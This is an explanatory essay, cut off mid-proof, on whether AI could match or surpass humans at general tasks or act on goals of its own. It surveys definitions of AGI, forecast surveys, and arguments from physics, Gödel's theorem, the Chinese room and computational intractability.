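# Whether AI could surpass humans at general tasks or become an independent agent, and what forecasts of when rest on

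## What is being asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things for which people use intelligence, such as translating, proving theorems or diagnosing a disease. For most of its history, the field produced narrow systems, such as a chess program that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word, can do a much wider range of work. They have given new urgency to the old questions of whether machines could come to match people at nearly everything and whether they could ever act as independent agents.

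People inside the field give very different answers. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought artificial general intelligence was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. Neither man attached a definition or a test to the claim, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in humans. Part of this is a dispute about facts, and part of it comes from people answering different questions:

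- Can a machine match or surpass humans across general tasks?
- Can a machine be an independent agent, one that acts on goals of its own?
- When, if ever, will either happen?

An answer to one of these questions settles less about the others than it seems to. Someone can consistently believe that machines will do every job in the economy by 2040 and that they will never want anything. A forecast of human-level performance in 2047 is about capability and gives no date for independence.

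### Where the bar stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it in nearly the same words, quoted in a survey of rival definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead takes a well-educated adult as the standard and uses the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds economic value and a degree of independence to the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the strictest human standard. The system must outperform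 the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Surveys of researchers often use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider when such machines could feasibly be built, whether or not anyone adopted them.

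Full automation of labour is defined by occupations instead of tasks, though it sounds like the same event as HLMI. It means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI even odds by 2047 but full automation even odds only by 2116. The gap persists in the latest round of the same survey series, conducted in December 2024, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but a survey's wording can evidently move its dates by decades.

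Papers also define HLMI differently. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey first published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom required only a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H stands for "human-level", and the machine must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

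Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) summarises three forms of it described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a mind like a human one but much faster, a large group of such minds working together, and a mind that can do what no human can. Yampolskiy reserves "AGI" for a system that could learn anything learnable. By that definition, AGI and superintelligence are the same, and humans fall short of both. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes breadth from level of ability by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

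A hypothetical system that excels at all desk work shows how much the choice matters. It drafts contracts, audits accounts, writes software and designs experiments better than good professionals, and for less money. Neither it nor any robot it controls can repair a leaking sink.

| Bar | Does the desk-work system clear it? |
|---|---|
| AGI as nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes, if "cognitive" leaves out physical work, as Goldfeder and colleagues take Hassabis to mean |
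| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense | Yes, if it beats the 90th-percentile professional; plumbing does not count |
| AGI in OpenAI's sense | Only if desk work makes up most economically valuable work and the system needs little supervision |
| HLMI in the sense of Grace and colleagues | No, because repairing a sink is a task |
| Full automation of labour | No, because plumbing is an occupation |
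| Superintelligence | Not yet, but it could get there without ever touching the sink |

A system could be superintelligent (the last row) without counting as HLMI if it couldn't do skilled trades, even though superintelligence sounds like a later stage. Survey respondents seem to expect the trades to lag. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and respondents thought most were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years, but for physically wiring a new home they put it at 17 years.

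Public claims about AGI also depend on how it is defined. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman put the field 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, by which he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Huang said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia.

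Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other families, and under the economic one it could not be decided without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems. The exercise is better evidence that different definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same claim.

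### Two senses of independence

An agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. Views differ on what else is required, including whether the goals must be the system's own, which the word "independent" leaves unclear. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out several definitions from computer science. Among them, Franklin and Graesser (1997) describe a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) describes systems that act to meet their design objectives.

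Operational independence is acting for long periods without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call something close to this "autonomy", and grade it from a system that can do only what its principal (whoever it works for) dictates up to one that performs all its tasks without oversight. Independent agency is acting on the system's own goals rather than goals set from outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goals on a separate scale, from a system with no goals to one that can generate its own without limit. Even a system at the top of that scale may not be an independent agent, because the goals it generates could all serve a purpose that somebody gave it.

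A trading program that an investment fund leaves unattended has high operational independence. It reads prices and decides what to buy and sell, perhaps for months and with millions of dollars at stake. But the fund set the program's goal, which is to make a profit within a limit on losses, and if the fund changed that goal, the program would pursue the new one just as steadily.

Now take a bacterium that swims towards sugar and turns the sugar into more of itself. Nobody assigned it the business of staying alive, and on the accounts of biological agency that reach down to single cells, that goal is its own. Suppose an experimenter puts it on a slide, controls its food and temperature, and leads it about by moving the source of the sugar. Hardly any operational independence remains, since a human choice lies behind each change of course, yet the goal has not changed hands. (Philosophers who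 tie agency to beliefs and desires would not grant a bacterium goals in the first place.)

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to operate independently, but not to have goals of its own. Longer unsupervised runs are evidence that a system can operate independently. Whether they are any evidence that it has its own goals depends on what makes a goal the system's own.

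### Impossible, not yet, and not this way

"Possible" has several senses too. A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if people could get the knowledge and resources to make it happen. A table with the best move for every position in Go is logically possible but not physically possible, because the positions outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The same table for chess would need something like 10^44 entries, fewer than there are atoms in the Earth. That table is physically possible, but nobody is going to build it. A program that runs on a phone can play chess better than any human without such a table.

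Saying that AGI is "possible in principle" means only that it is logically and physically possible, not that anyone could find out how to make it.

Denials also differ in strength. "Never" requires an obstacle that more time and money cannot remove. Someone who says "not this century" may agree that the thing can be done and think only that the problem is hard or progress slow. "Not by this method" sets no date, since a researcher may think large language models are a dead end and still expect another design to succeed within ten years. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, point towards world models, which are internal models that a system can use to predict its surroundings and plan.

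These denials are easy to confuse, but a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews found much more support for one than the other. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 3.9% thought AGI unachievable. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but nearly all of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary must have thought one was possible.

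### What a date in a forecast means

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date. The combined forecast that Grace and colleagues report gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This chance can only rise or stay level as the date gets later, and the median date is the year in which it reaches 50%. The other 50% covers later years and may include some chance that the event never happens. The median need not be the most likely year, and a forecaster who gives "never" more than 50% has no median date.

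Some methods cannot record the belief that HLMI will never come. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution to them and averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution approaches 100% as the years go on, so a respondent who believed HLMI would never come could at most be recorded as expecting it very late.

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answer (the middle one when answers are ranked) to the first question was 80%. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

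Multiplying the two figures gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rather than even odds. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, sometime in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two median answers may come from different people. The HLMI dates are also conditional, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

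### The views

Some of the main views are compatible. Someone who thinks AGI is near must also think it is possible in principle, but may still think that no machine will ever have goals of its own. The philosopher David Chalmers and Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, both argue that machines could surpass humans, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

People who say "impossible" deny different things. The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* draws on the philosopher Edward Feser, who objects that a behavioural test cannot tell genuine intelligence from clever simulation, an objection that would stand even if machines did every job in the economy. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computation could reproduce human mathematical understanding. LeCun makes a different claim when he says that general intelligence does not exist, since he thinks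 humans are specialised too and wants machines that exceed them. The biologist Johannes Jaeger denies that AI can have agency, which he ties to the way living things make and maintain themselves.

Mint's *Future of AI* lists LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among those who think human-like AI is a long way off, and Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman among those who expect AGI within a couple of years. Some near-term forecasts are for a narrower milestone than AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers.

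| View | Holders | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Chalmers, Goertzel | That logic or physics sets a ceiling at the human level |
| Impossible | Feser, Penrose | That computation could amount to genuine intelligence (Feser) or reproduce human understanding (Penrose) |
| Never an agent | Jaeger | That a machine running a program could have goals of its own |
| Far off | LeCun, Li | That present systems are close to human-like intelligence |
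| Near | Amodei, Altman | That AGI is still decades away |

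## The view that nothing in principle stands in the way

Defenders of this view point to the human brain, which is made of ordinary matter, uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, and already does everything AGI would have to do. If a computer can reproduce whatever a physical object does, it can reproduce what a brain does, so human-level performance by a machine breaks no law of nature.

### The argument from physics

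Premise by premise, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. A universal computer (one that can run any program) can simulate any finite physical system.
3. An accurate enough simulation responds to inputs as the original would.
4. So a universal computer could respond to inputs as a brain does.

There is good evidence that the brain is a physical system. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) notes that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Someone who disagrees has to hold that something nonphysical influences the brain and changes what the body does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence of such an influence. He does not call the matter entirely settled.

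The claim about simulation is a conjecture known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Their thesis is about procedures, so it does not cover physical systems such as storms or brains. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) extended it to nature by claiming that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. By "perfectly" he meant that, with the right program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the system.

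An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system in classical physics, because the system's quantities vary continuously and the machine has too few possible inputs to represent every state. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of fully distinguishable states. He left open whether every finite system in nature meets that condition, but he saw a reason to think so in the theory of black holes, which allows only a finite number of states inside a surface of a given area. The postulates of quantum theory alone do not rule out processes that no computer could simulate, though nobody has found one.

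Deutsch compared the principle's status to that of the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute the principle, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would.

The argument about brains needs much less than this principle, because it concerns only one kind of object and an approximate simulation would be enough. Brains are warm and noisy, and the same person gives different answers to the same question on different days. A simulation whose errors were smaller than that noise might not predict what a particular brain would do next, but it would do something that the brain might well have done. The argument doesn't depend on quantum computers either, because classical computers can compute all the same functions, though some of them more slowly.

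This weaker version fails if, as Penrose holds, the brain relies on some process that no computer can simulate even roughly. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanism, one that uses unusual quantum processes, and that engineers might build a device that uses them too. Such a device would be a machine that matched a human, though not a computer in the ordinary sense.

### Emulation and evolution

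Chalmers also gives two arguments that human-level AI will actually come, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. That is a lower bar than AGI. In the emulation argument, to emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

- The human brain is a machine.
- Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
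- If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban, that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition is this narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented AI. Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of the outcome then depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which the argument does not provide.

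The argument depends most on the premise about capacity, because that premise moves from what physics allows to what people will be able to do. Chalmers supports it by claiming that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes and by pointing to the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines. If nobody could ever measure a brain well enough to emulate it, the premise would be false, so this obstacle would not count as a defeater.

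The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster by using their intelligence. Chalmers adds that evolution must have worked mechanically and without miracles, and he counts extraordinary luck as a miracle.

The evolutionary argument is weakest against the objection that intelligence may have evolved here by luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it happens easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pressed this objection, though they also thought that the separate evolution of intelligence in creatures such as octopuses was some evidence against it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary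 argument should be secondary to the one from emulation.

Neither argument alone shows that AI could surpass humans. A more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain, although it might run faster. Chalmers therefore relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning is extendible but human reproduction is not. An opponent could say that nothing can be more intelligent than humans, or that humans can build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, and it is hard to see why either would be true.

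The argument for superintelligence needs a stronger assumption, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would never stop, but they would total only about 21%. The claim that AI could exceed the best humans is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it could exceed them without limit.

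### How much computation a brain's work might take

Matching the human brain could be physically possible but require an impractically large computer. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines whether it would. The report measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs each second.

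Carlsmith relied most on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance on tasks. These ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range. As a check, he took parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaled up the computation those systems need to the size of the whole brain. He also used the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound. He discussed only briefly a fourth method, based on how much information the brain moves around.

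He judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10^21. In 2020 a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 performed around 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached 10^15 for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, exceeded the top of the main range.

These numbers rest on large assumptions. Carlsmith assumed that a sufficiently powerful computer can perform any cognitive task that a brain can, so his estimate is not evidence for that claim. He also assumed enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy. Above all, he assumed the right software, without estimating how hard it would be to create. His figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. He also stressed that he was not a neuroscientist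 and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

Carlsmith's own examples suggest that computing power is a smaller part of the problem than missing knowledge. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

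### Copying a brain or matching what it does

The most direct attack on the argument from physics accepts that brains are physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, are strict materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Their objection is that nobody can know them. In quantum mechanics, the evolution of an isolated system over a time *t* follows from

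U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of all the parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying U(t) to the starting state gives the later state. To use the formula on a brain, someone would have to write down *H* and the starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and for the surroundings, since the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one has such equations or could measure the starting state.

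This argument seems right against a particle-by-particle copy. It is much weaker against an emulation at the level of neurons, which would leave out nearly all of that detail, although the difficulty of emulating the roundworm suggests that even this coarser job is hard. The argument does not affect whether emulation is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that their thesis is about the models people can obtain and is compatible with simulation being possible in principle.

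The broader reply is that a machine can do what a brain does without copying one, just as aircraft fly without copying feathers. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, made this reply to an earlier book by the same two critics. He distinguishes between reproducing the internal steps a person takes to reach an answer and producing suitable answers by any means. General AI needs only the second. It does not need to match a particular person, since anything within the wide range of human ability would count.

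Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that no known mathematics can fully model a system as complex as the brain. But they have not shown that no mathematics ever could, which would require a proof like the one that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They also set a very high standard for an adequate model. People drive cars and hold conversations with a partial and often mistaken picture of the world, and a machine could presumably do the same.

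In replying to the demand for a perfect copy, Rapaport shows that nobody needs to copy the brain, but not that anyone can match it in some other way. Landgrebe and Smith think that learning from data will fail too, because past human behaviour is not a reliable sample of future behaviour.

### What neural networks can represent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by trial and correction. If intelligent behaviour is also a function, from what a system takes in to what it does, a well-known theorem seems to help answer whether a network can represent it.

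The universal approximation theorem gives a partial yes. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network *g* with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

that differs from *f* by less than ε at every input in the set. *A*, *b* and *C* hold the parameters, and σ is a fixed function applied to each hidden unit. Almost any continuous σ will do, as long as it is not a polynomial. The hidden layer may have to be enormous.

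The theorem shows less than it might seem to, because polynomials of high enough degree can approximate continuous functions just as closely, and nobody takes that as a sign that polynomials will soon do skilled human work. Landgrebe and Smith identify three things the theorem leaves out.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of parameters exists, but not that training on a finite number of examples will find it.

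The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the original set. A network could match a wave perfectly between 0 and 10 and give nonsense at 11, and the theorem would still hold. People constantly face situations unlike any they have met before. A difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

The theorem also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, but the right answer to "Is it open?" depends on who is asking, where they are standing and what they said a minute ago. A defender can include all of that in the input, and there may then be a definite function again. But hardly any input will occur twice, which makes the function harder to learn from examples. So the theorem removes one possible obstacle, that networks might be unable to represent the right behaviour at all, but it doesn't make that behaviour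 easier to learn.

### Turing's replies

Many of the objections to machine intelligence still in use are older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. According to his friend Robin Gandy, Turing meant the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to get people to take computers seriously as more than calculators.

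Some of the nine objections, such as the claim that God gives souls only to humans, have few defenders now, but the mathematical one has lasted. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and related results show that for any computer there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that nobody had shown humans to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that finding one machine's mistake does not show that a person can outdo every possible machine. The philosopher J.R. Lucas and later Penrose developed fuller versions of the objection.

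Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because a person who writes a set of rules does not see all their consequences at once. He also suggested building a program like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Modern machine learning strengthens his reply, since engineers write the training procedure and not the system's answers.

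Turing considered the objection that no list of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. He replied that this concerns rules people consciously follow, and that their behaviour could obey laws of nature without their having such a list. Another objection was that nerves work continuously while digital computers move in steps. Turing replied that the interrogator in his imitation game could not exploit the difference, because a digital computer can imitate a slightly inaccurate analogue device by choosing among nearby answers at random, with suitable probabilities. This was an early form of the argument that a simulation of the brain need only be accurate to within the brain's own noise.

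The objection from consciousness can stand even if a machine passes every test. On this view, a machine that writes a sonnet has not matched a poet unless it felt something. Turing answered that nobody can directly check what another person feels either, and that people politely assume others think. He did not claim to have solved the mystery of consciousness, but he thought the question of whether machines can think could be answered first.

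### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave this kind of objection its best-known form. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. To those outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the man runs one and still understands no Chinese.

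One common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not know what any character meant. Other critics imagined a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is what emulation would involve. Searle responded that a man could do the same thing by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Chalmers, however, holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain, as well as the same outputs, would understand too.

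The two sides can agree about capability without settling that question, because Searle's thought experiment assumes a room that gives excellent answers. If the room could also draft contracts and design vaccines, the contracts would be binding and the vaccines would work whether or not the room understood them. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Searle also accepted that some machines can think, since he called human bodies and brains machines. He denied only that a program alone was enough for thought.

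The Chinese room argument could matter more for independent agency than for performance at tasks. If a system must understand a goal for that goal to be its own, then even excellent performance won't show that it has goals of its own. The argument from physics establishes at most that a computer could behave like a person who has goals.

The argument strongly supports the claim that machines with human-level capability are possible in principle, but it does not show how to build one. Chalmers mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, and doubts only that direct programming is likely to succeed.

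Chalmers's premises do not imply a date for human-level AI. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. When a critic doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as a brain within centuries, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for whatever else mattered inside the neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

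## The view that machines cannot reach general intelligence

The best-developed arguments that machines will never match people across general tasks rest on a theorem in logic, the resources needed to learn from examples, and the difficulty of modelling anything as complex as a brain. A proof that no computer can match people would rule out more than a proof that training cannot produce general intelligence, which would leave room for programs made in other ways. Even the first proof would leave room for machines that are not computers. None of these arguments bears directly on whether AI could become an independent agent.

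### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's mind

J.R. Lucas published his version of the mathematical objection in 1961, eleven years after Turing answered a simpler one. It starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G(F), making F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

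Lucas's argument then runs:

1. A computer follows fixed rules, so the mathematics it can prove consists of the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and can handle arithmetic, the computer cannot prove G(F).
3. A human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot.
5. The same reasoning works against any other computer, so no computer is the equal of the mathematician's mind.

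Lucas thought the first step followed from what a machine is. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against him, quotes his view that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Lucas's argument still has supporters. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay arguing that the mind is not a computer, relies on Lucas and Penrose for the claim that mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do.

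Most critics attack the third step. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true only if she knows that F is consistent. What Gödel's reasoning gives her is a conditional,

Con(F) → G(F)

where Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent. The computer can prove this conditional too, because Gödel's reasoning uses nothing beyond arithmetic. By Gödel's second theorem, the computer cannot prove Con(F) itself. The mathematician is therefore ahead only if she knows that F is consistent, and Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that nothing in the theorem gives her that knowledge.

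For a small, familiar system she may well have it. But in this argument F has to include everything a human mathematician could ever prove, so it would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking whether it contained a contradiction. Mathematicians have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be obvious truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

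Penrose's answer has two parts. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but they can recognise and correct them, and he found it incredible that the methods they use at their most careful should be unsound underneath. He also gave an argument, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and in later replies to critics, that does not require anyone to inspect F. In his shorthand, "I am F" means that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to humans. A mathematician reasons about herself like this:

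1. She supposes that she is F.
2. She trusts her own methods of proof to lead only to truths, so she concludes that everything F proves is true.
3. She adds "I am F" to F as an extra axiom and calls the result F′. If her supposition is right, everything F′ proves is true as well.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that she is F, and F′ should contain whatever she can work out from that supposition.
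6. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

The argument now depends on the mathematician's trust in her own methods. In a 1995 review of the book, Chalmers replied that this trust itself produces the contradiction. He used reasoning close to Gödel's to show that anyone who knows some arithmetic, believes that all their own conclusions are true and reasons freely from that belief will contradict themselves, whether or not they are a computer. She can avoid the contradiction by being less sure that her conclusions are all true, but then the argument no longer rules out that she is a computer.

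That reply seems right to me in the sense that matters here: it leaves a possibility that neither Lucas nor Penrose excludes.

Human mathematical reasoning might follow a sound formal system, although no human could ever identify that system and be certain it is sound. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that humans can never solve. He hoped for the first, but claimed to have established only that one or the other is true.

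The argument also needs an ideal mathematician, with endless time and no errors, because only such a person could outdo every consistent machine. Rapaport quotes the logician Stewart Shapiro, who asks which machine, which outputs and which human the comparison concerns. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and some computer could print them all. The argument's first step is also doubtful, because a computer can follow its rules perfectly while running a program that guesses, asserts falsehoods and later withdraws them. Gödel's theorem does not limit what such a program asserts, since its assertions need not be consistent.

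If Penrose's argument were sound, it would rule out general intelligence in all computers, including quantum ones. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) therefore classes it as a claim about what is computable at all. The argument would not rule out all machines, because engineers might build a device that uses whatever physical process Penrose thinks the brain uses.

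Even then, the consequences for AGI would be unclear. A computer that could not prove its own Gödel sentence might still outperform every working mathematician, because mathematicians' work does not depend on proving that sentence. Penrose believes that ordinary understanding draws on the same ability to go beyond computation, which would make the gap between humans and computers much wider, but Gödel's theorem does not support that belief.

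### The cost of learning from examples

The second argument grants that thinking may be a form of computation, but disputes that engineers can therefore build a thinking system in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

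A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, *n*. If a method takes *n*³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps, which a computer can do in under a second. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like system by learning from human data under highly idealised conditions. Her task is the AI-by-Learning problem. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might display in it. She also has a limit K on the length of the program she may produce. She must find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

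Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and vertical bars denote a set's size. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) must be non-negligible, meaning that for large *n* it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed number *d*. Dr Ingenia's method need not work every time, but its probability of success must also be non-negligible.

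This is a very low bar. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the required margin over guessing is one in ten thousand, so a program that behaved like a human 5.01% of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement because, if meeting even this one is intractable, building something properly human-like must be at least as hard.

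They call their result the Ingenia theorem. Their proof uses Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of *n* bits, *x*, with a single bit, *y*. The solver is promised that one of two things is true and must say which. Either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that length does better than a coin toss by more than a minute margin. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work on the difficulty of learning programs implies that, under standard assumptions, no feasible method can do this in general.

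The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in a feasible time.
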